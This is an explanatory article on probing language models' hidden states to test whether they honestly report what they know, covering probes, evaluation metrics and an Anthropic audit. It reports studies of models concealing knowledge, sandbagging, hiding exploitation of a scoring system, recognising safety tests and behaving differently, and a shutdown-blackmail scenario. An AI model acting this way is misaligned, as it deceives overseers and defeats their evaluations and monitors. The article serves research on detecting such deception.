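# Checking a language model's honesty about its knowledge by reading its internal states, and what happens when training weakens the signal

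## What does it mean for a model to be honest about what it knows?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, based on patterns it learned from a large body of text. People sometimes ask a model whether it knows a certain fact or can do a certain task, and act on the reply. The model can deny knowing something it knows or claim knowledge it lacks, and the reply alone may not show whether it has done either. But a developer can record the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces the reply. One proposed honesty check is to infer from these numbers what the model knows and compare that with what it says it knows. The check works only if the numbers differ depending on whether the model knows something, and further training can shrink that difference.

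### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards governing what AI systems assert, defines a system as honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods.

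*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an honest answer as the one that the speaker's own picture of the world makes most probable, even if that answer is false. In an example from the paper, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside, he repeats the call, which is honest but false. A second referee has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but false, but unlike the first referee, he had the correct information.

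Tests of factual knowledge are therefore poor measures of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two by asking each model about a fact in a situation that rewarded a false answer, and then asking about the same fact neutrally, several times. They took a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief and counted an answer that contradicted it under pressure as a lie. None of the leading models of early 2025 whose results they show was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60).

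Usage of these words varies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls a model truthful when it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is honesty in the sense above. Under the same document, Claude can decline to share information without being dishonest. A model that knows an answer can therefore say "I won't say" without lying about its knowledge, but it would be lying if it said "I don't know".

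*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time overall and attaches "60% sure" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers have identical scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this problem for cases of this kind.

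A model can also greatly overestimate its chances of success and still rank problems informatively, and an honesty check mostly needs the ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Even so, a randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

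### The four cases

The question "Who found Neptune with a telescope in September 1846?" has a settled answer, Johann Galle. A model either knows that answer or doesn't, and it either gives a name or says it doesn't know.

| | The model claims to know | The model says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| It has the answer | Knows and says so: "Johann Galle" | Knows and denies it: "I don't know" |
| It lacks the answer | Lacks it and claims it: "Urbain Le Verrier" | Lacks it and admits it: "I don't know" |

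The two replies in the right-hand column are identical, so nobody can tell by reading them which is a true report about the model and which is false. Wrong names raise the same problem, because a model that has the answer "Galle" can write "Le Verrier" on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can give the same wrong output whether the answer is hidden or missing.

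*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives a clear example of a model that denies what it knows. The model was trained to believe that its user is a woman and to keep this secret. When the user asks for a French translation, it uses feminine word endings. When the user asks directly about their gender, it writes "I do know the user is female" in its private reasoning, but replies that it has no information about this. A model can also deny knowledge without being trained to keep a secret. Training a model to be cautious makes it refuse some questions it could answer, a side effect that *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls an alignment tax.

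*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested the bottom row by putting 3,000 questions to 14 models that should not have been able to answer them. The questions concerned invented entities, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details that the researchers had deleted from a supplied document. Depending on the model, between 28% and 86% of the responses held back or hedged, and between 11% and 65% gave wrong answers without hedging. An automatic classifier labelled the responses. In a sample that people checked, it undercounted restraint by about 14 points, so the differences between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The models also correctly answered some questions about obscure facts that the researchers had assumed they didn't know, so deciding which row a question belongs in takes evidence too.

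A model that claims to have an answer it lacks may or may not be dishonest. If everything in it points firmly to Le Verrier, it is sincere but wrong, like the first referee. If it has no settled answer and names someone anyway, it is bluffing. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) similarly divides honesty into self-knowledge (knowing the limits of what one knows) and self-expression (giving the right answer when one has it). The sincere error is a failure of self-knowledge, and the denial is a failure of self-expression.

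"Has the answer" also needs a cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues treat knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by the fraction of repeated attempts that are correct, so a model that names Galle six times in ten knows the answer to degree 0.6. Dingeto, working with multiple-choice questions, counts an item as known only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options, which screens out lucky guesses and a bias toward one position, such as option B.

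Two practical uses depend on telling the cases apart. The first is capability testing, in which developers check whether a model can do dangerous things. They read a low score as inability, which assumes that the model tried, but it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. One model trained by Cooney and colleagues does badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would conclude that it is weak at mathematics. The second use is checking unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as hazardous biology. If the model then fails questions on the subject, the developer needs to know whether the knowledge is gone (erasure) or the model is withholding it (concealment).

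Researchers still need to examine a model's internal states to check its honesty, even if behavioural training improves. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because a model that has learned to give the answers its evaluators would approve can behave identically to an honest one throughout training. Honesty is also defined by whether a model's statements match its beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that the concept has no working definition when researchers cannot see what a model takes to be true.

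### Hidden states and probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes something from that token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes this accumulating list, called the residual stream, as a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. A hidden state, or activation, is the list at one layer and one token.

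The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 20-token question produces about 2.6 million numbers. Researchers often read the hidden states at the question's last token because each position draws only on the text before it, and the last can draw on the whole question. They also have to choose which layer to read. In one reading of Google's gemma-2-9b across 43 layers, Dingeto found the sign of a concealed answer strongest at layer 24 and faint near the first and last layers.

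A readout is any rule that turns hidden states into a score or a description. The most common is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the score would be 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. To find the weights, a researcher collects hidden states from two groups of questions, those the model is known to have answers to and those it is known to lack answers to. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights until the first group scores high and the second low. Scores above a chosen threshold are classified as "knows", so a score of 0.7 would be classified that way if the threshold were 0.5.

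Probes need little extra compute, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes in its Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe in the paper did this as well as a separate language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along it a given state lies. This helps show how a model's words and its internal states can disagree. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction that tracks whether the model's answer is right and another, almost perpendicular to it, that tracks the confidence the model states. Reading the first direction therefore gives information about correctness that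 the stated confidence leaves out.

### Measuring how well a probe does

Suppose a probe scores ten questions, five that the model can answer and five that it cannot.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Model has the answer | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Model lacks the answer | 0.65, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe labels four of the five known questions "knows", a true positive rate of 80%, and gives the same label to one of the five unknown questions, a false positive rate of 20%. If the model had said "I don't know" to all ten, the probe would have wrongly flagged one honest answer as hiding knowledge and missed one false denial, on the known question that scored 0.30.

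Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Both are 80% here, so it is 0.80. Averaging the two keeps a probe from scoring well just because one group is much larger. Guessing gives 0.5 when there are two classes but 0.25 for Dingeto's probe, which picks one answer out of four, so the same score can be poor in one experiment and respectable in another.

AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a random known question scores higher than a random unknown one, so it needs no threshold. The known question scores higher in 21 of the table's 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 71% that Khaitan and colleagues found for their open problems is an AUC.

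A monitor can have a high AUC but a low detection rate. If the 0.65 in the bottom row were 0.95, the AUC would still be 0.72, but any threshold strict enough to flag none of the unknown questions would then miss every known one. Real monitors use strict thresholds to limit false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a monitor for AI agents with an AUC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The sample was two short of Gao's 40-case minimum, so the zero is a rough figure, but it is far below what one would expect from an AUC of 0.922.

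### Separability and attenuation

Separability is how well two classes of hidden states can be told apart. In the sketch below, which uses made-up data, each mark is one question, placed by its probe score from low (left) to high (right). An x is a question the model can answer, and an o is one it cannot.

```
earlier model    o o oo ooo oo x o  xx xxx xx x  x

later model         o oo xoo xoxo xoxo xxox xx
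```

In the earlier model the groups barely overlap, and the AUC is 0.99. In the later one they overlap much more, and the AUC is 0.77. Any threshold in the second row makes more mistakes than a good threshold in the first. Attenuation is a fall in separability after further training. It can happen because the averages of the two groups move closer together or because each group spreads out. Both changes lower d′, which is the distance between the averages divided by the groups' common standard deviation.

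Retraining can also make a check unreliable without weakening the signal. If every score in the table of ten questions rises by 0.25 and the threshold stays at 0.5, the false positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, while the AUC stays at 0.84 because the order of the scores has not changed. Similarly, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that carrying safety probes over from one released version of a model to the next changed their false positive rates but hardly changed their AUC. Resetting the threshold corrects a shift in scores but not an overlap between the two groups. Groups that overlap along one probe's direction may still be separate along another, which a probe retrained on the later model might find.

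## How is an honesty check built from hidden states?

Most honesty checks that use a probe follow the same seven steps, from choosing the questions to comparing the probe's reading with the model's response.

### The recipe

1. Choose the questions. Both groups should resemble each other in subject, length and wording. If every unanswerable question concerned chemistry and every answerable one football, a probe could score well just by detecting chemistry.

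2. Label what the model knows. The developer asks each question many times, in a setting where the model has no reason to hide anything. Using the measure of Kadavath and colleagues, the fraction of attempts that are correct, a developer might label a question "knows" at nine correct answers in ten or better, "lacks" at one in ten or worse, and discard the rest.

3. Record the hidden states. The model processes each question again while the developer saves the hidden state at a chosen token, often the last, for every layer that might prove useful. Some designs add a follow-up question after the model's reply, such as whether it has just lied, and read the hidden states there.

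4. Fit a direction. The developer fits the probe's weights using only part of the questions, the training set.

5. Choose the layer. The developer fits a probe at each layer and compares their AUCs on a second set of questions that played no part in the fitting. The best of 32 noisy results owes something to luck, so the final measurement needs a third set that nobody has used for any choice.

6. Set the threshold. Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of the questions the model cannot answer, and the second set contains 200 of these. The threshold then goes between their tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores.

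7. Compare the reading with the statement. If a question scores above the threshold and the model says "I don't know", the check flags possible concealment. If it scores below and the model confidently names someone, the check flags a possible bluff.

A flag is only a reason to look further, because if concealment is rare, most flagged denials may be honest. For example, if 20 of 1,000 denials are false, a check with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would catch 16 of the false denials but also flag 49 honest ones.

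### Fitting the direction

The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's. Write h for a hidden state, μ₁ for the average over questions the model can answer, and μ₀ for the average over those it cannot. The difference-of-means direction w and the score are:

```
w = μ₁ − μ₀
score(h) = w · h
```

The dot stands for the probe's weighted sum. Here is a made-up example with two numbers per hidden state instead of thousands.

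| | Hidden states | Average | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the answer | (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 2) | (3, 2) | 5, 9, 10 |
| Model lacks the answer | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 4, 4 |

The direction is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), so the first hidden state scores 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The average scores are 8 and 3, and the common standard deviation is about 2.24, so d′ is about 2.2. A threshold of 5.5, halfway between the averages, would misclassify the known question that scored 5, while a threshold of 4.5 classifies all six questions correctly. If a new question produces the hidden state (3, 1), it scores 7, so the check would classify it as "knows" and flag a reply of "I don't know".

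A logistic probe turns the score into a probability, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to make the probabilities match the labels:

```
p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))
loss = −[ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ], averaged over the training set
```

Here b is a fixed offset, and y is 1 for "knows" and 0 for "lacks". With w = (2, 1) and b = −4.5, the new hidden state (3, 1) gets a score of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, which corresponds to a 0.92 probability of "knows". If the right label is "knows", the loss is 0.08. If it is "lacks", the loss is 2.58, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

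The two methods can disagree when one of the numbers is noisy. Suppose the second number also varies with question length, which makes its spread within each group four times as wide. The known questions become (2, −2), (3, 6) and (4, 2), and the unknown ones (0, 1), (1, 5) and (2, −3). The averages haven't changed, so the difference-of-means direction is still (2, 1), but one known question now scores 2 and one unknown question scores 7. A logistic fit can reduce the weight on the noisy number. With weights of (2, 0.1), the lowest known score is 3.8 and the highest unknown score is 3.7, so the groups are narrowly separated.

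When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the training set has only 1,000 questions, a probe can almost always classify every training question correctly, even if the labels are random. Developers therefore penalise large weights during fitting and judge the probe only on questions left out of the training set.

### Classifiers for true and false statements

An early version of this method used statements instead of questions. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false sentences by replacing the correct value with one from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the hidden state at the final word, and trained a small neural network to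 predict whether the sentence was true.

The classifier was always tested on a topic it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about, say, cities. On OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model from Meta, average accuracy was 71% at layer 20, the best of the five layers tested, and 64% at the last layer. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, the best result was 83%, at layer 16. Guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences alone explains little of the result.

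Azaria and Mitchell also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, to measure how accurate it could become by memorising. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels.

A second test shows why the layer and threshold should be chosen using fresh data from the setting where the check will run. OPT-6.7b wrote 245 factual sentences of its own, which three people checked. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the layer-20 classifier's accuracy fell to 60%, and layer 28 did best, at 64%. The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, but fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 for layer 28, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They could not explain why the best layer changed. GPT-4, a much stronger model, was 84% accurate when asked whether each sentence was true.

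When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b directly whether a sentence was true, without giving it examples, its accuracy never exceeded 52%. Its hidden states contained information that was missing from its answers. But OPT-6.7b was not trained to follow instructions, so the gap is more likely due to poor question-answering ability than to dishonesty.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark plotted the hidden states of simple true and false statements and found that the two groups separated along a straight line. Probes fitted on one set of statements often worked on others with different subjects and structure. Shifting hidden states along this line as the model ran made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference-of-means direction carried over to new statements about as well as directions from other methods, and it had more influence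 on the model's output. That influence matters for an honesty check because a probe can pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

A statement-truth probe is better suited to checking a model's claims than its statements that it doesn't know. If a model writes "Urbain Le Verrier found Neptune with a telescope in September 1846" and the probe scores the sentence as false, the model may have written something its hidden states represent as false. "I don't know" contains no claim about Neptune to score, so a developer has to supply candidate answers and see whether the model's hidden states single one out, as in Dingeto's recognition test. The probe's labels also record what is true in the world, so a perfect probe of the model's beliefs would disagree with the labels wherever those beliefs are false.

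### Searching for consistency without labels

When a model knows things that people cannot check, people cannot label them as true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no human labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

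The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). A probe assigns each text a probability of being true. The fitting procedure knows nothing about the right answers and looks for weights that make this loss small:

```
consistency = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²
confidence  = [ the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) ]²
loss        = consistency + confidence, averaged over all pairs
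```

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If it gives both 0.9, which is contradictory, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving 0.5 to every answer.

A probe could also be perfectly consistent and confident by detecting only whether a text ends in "Yes", since it would give every x⁺ a probability of 1 and every x⁻ a probability of 0. To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from all the "Yes" states, and does the same for "No". The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping p for 1 − p throughout a perfectly consistent set of pairs leaves the loss unchanged. Someone has to determine the sign another way.

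The main objection is that many other features satisfy the same rule. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city. It could give "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 for questions that mention a city, and the reverse for all others. Its loss would be zero, although its outputs would contain no information about which answer is correct. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves this for arbitrary features.

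A linear probe can only find such a rule if the hidden states represent the property along a direction, and the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The same paper therefore reports experiments. In one, the researchers randomly added one of two irrelevant words to prompts about film reviews. The search then tended to sort the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive.

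According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the words "Yes" and "No", and the search then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the pairs into clusters with similar hidden states and subtracting the averages within each cluster. This removes an irrelevant feature if the clusters happen to separate the pairs by that feature.

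A readout of belief should therefore be consistent, but consistency isn't enough to show that a readout tracks belief. A developer still needs some questions with known answers to test what the search has found. For subjects that nobody can check, the developer has to trust that the direction carries over from easier ones. The method's practical gain was also modest. Azaria and Mitchell put it at about four percentage points of accuracy over simply asking the model.

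### Translating hidden states into text

Each of these probes measures one property that a researcher chose in advance or hoped to find, but an auditor often doesn't know which property to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a readout, developed at the AI company Anthropic, that describes a hidden state in ordinary language.

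A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a hidden state inserted where one token would normally go, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor sees only that description and tries to produce the original hidden state. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the hidden state came from.

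Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. With h for the original hidden state, ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average hidden state, the objective and the usual measure of success are:

```
loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the difference at each position and adding up the squares. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average error were also 0.08, and always guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.4, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The autoencoders in the paper reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

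The reconstructor learns by regression, with each update moving its output closer to the true hidden state. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information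 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Unspoken beliefs in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, to look for things the model represented internally but did not say. One concern was that the model might recognise a safety test and behave better than it otherwise would. One test measures whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of one hidden state included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

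To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. Claude also counted as aware in two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using it for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

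No one can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. It rose when they pushed the model's hidden states in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them the opposite way. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the descriptions are related to the model's suspicion, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thought it was being tested a fifth of the time.

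The measure can also miss beliefs that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in its written responses, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even tokens right next to an open mention of testing produced descriptions that did not refer to it. A belief's absence from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

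In another case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy, without having planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, also detected the early calculation and showed that it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

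Another experiment used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned these flaws and sometimes named the study, even though the autoencoder had not been trained on those documents. AI agents without access to the model's training data could use the descriptions to find the cause of its behaviour.

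Here the researchers knew what the model was hiding, so the result is stronger evidence than the Opus 4.6 cases. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it had the same knowledge and might have supplied some of it without finding it in the hidden state. That may not matter to an auditor looking for any trace of a secret, but an honesty check on a particular answer needs to show what the model represented when it gave that answer. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the flaws in the scoring system, but those from one trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not.

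Descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a Korean dynasty's records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's beliefs.

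The compute required limits where the method can run. A linear probe needs one multiplication per number in the hidden state, while the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes. According to the paper, the practical limit is roughly 10,000 tokens of a transcript, and long audits can exceed that.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its text reveals less of what led to an answer. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect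 hidden states, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

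## What must hold for a reading to count as verification?

A monitor that reads hidden states can be useful without being reliable enough to settle whether a model is honest. Suppose someone asks a model who found Neptune, the model replies "I don't know", and the probe's score is low, as one would expect if the model lacked the answer. To conclude that the reply was honest, a developer has to accept six premises:

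1. The model represents whether it knows the answer. If it doesn't, there is nothing to read, and no probe will beat guessing on new questions.
2. The readout tracks that representation, and not something that usually accompanies it. If this fails, the check works only until the two come apart. A probe that really tracked how famous a question's subject is would flag an honest "I don't know" about some obscure detail of Neptune's discovery.
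3. The labels behind the readout are right about what the model believes. If they aren't, the measured error rates only describe agreement with faulty labels. When one in ten supposed lies is sincere, a perfect detector will seem to miss 10% of lies.
4. The relation between hidden states and knowledge carries over from the tests to the deployed model and the contexts where people use it. If it doesn't, the test results may be accurate, but they describe a different situation.
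5. The developer knows the error rates at the threshold in use. Otherwise the scores may still rank questions correctly, but nobody can say how likely an unflagged denial is to be false.
6. Nobody has optimised the model against the readout. Such optimisation, under which Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors, can defeat a readout, and a reassuring score would then no longer be evidence of honesty.

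### Whether there is a belief to read

A language model trained to predict the next token might still have beliefs, because tracking what is true could help it predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that researchers who deny that such a model can have beliefs confuse its goal with its means. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about returns but needs accurate beliefs about companies to get them. Only experiments can show whether a given model tracks what is true.

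A model could also behave as if it had a belief without containing anything a probe could find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a system that looks up every reply in a huge stored table. Some replies might be deceptive, but their positions in the table wouldn't help anyone predict which others are. Their more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them. They don't expect language models to work exactly like this, but if one did something similar, a probe could find nothing even though the model knew the answer.

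Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite readings, and rewording a sentence should not change its reading.
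- Uniformity: the same rule for reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose an experimenter alters the hidden states so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are each insufficient alone. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, and most of those are also easy to verify online, so an accurate reading may be tracking that property instead of truth. Features other than truth can be just as coherent, as with contrast-consistent search. A uniform representation is more useful to the people reading it, but a model might track truth differently for each subject. Use is hard to test because a belief's effect depends on what the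 model is trying to do, and accurate beliefs would help it whether it was informing people or deceiving them.

Probes can measure the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated sentences, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found probes that tracked whether a reply followed instructions.

Even a probe that reads beliefs correctly may not measure how confident the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence term in contrast-consistent search pushes the probe toward extreme values even when the model is unsure. If the probe assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation, this term is 0.16, but with 0.99 and 0.01 it falls to 0.0001.

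### Labelling what a model believes

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex, as a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden.

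Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure but added stage directions such as "I snap to attention", so it may have been writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was sincere. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a single request to stop role-playing almost always worked.

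A developer who looks for knowingly false statements instead of deception doesn't have to prove intent, but still has to prove what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

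When a model role-plays, von Klinski and colleagues judge its statements against what its default assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, they count this as a lie even if the character believes it, because users see the same misinformation either way. But someone who judged the reply by the character's beliefs would label it honest, and so would report different error rates for the same probe.

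In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing historical figures such as Darwin changes what a model represents as true. Prompting and fine-tuning on in-character answers changed what the model said but barely moved a truth probe's scores. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false beliefs from the character's era rose by only 0.05 after this fine-tuning. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. This raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

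These results support treating a model's default beliefs as intact during most prompted role-play. But they depend on probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

### New models and new contexts

Emergent misalignment also rotated the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions before and after were roughly 55 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each retrained model. The original probe showed equal or larger shifts in belief, so the rotation didn't change their conclusion, but they had to run both probes to establish this.

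Context can matter even when the model stays the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer questions about renting computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. When asked, the model denied having this goal to both enterprise and free customers. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free customers.

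The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when serving a free customer. If so, the probe was right in both settings, but an auditor who tested only the free service would find no sign of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and behave differently, so the measured error rates would not hold in deployment.

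### What a clean reading is worth

If a probe doesn't flag a denial, the remaining chance that the denial is false depends on the chance beforehand, written π, and on the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

```
P(false | no flag) = π(1 − TPR) / [ π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR) ]
```

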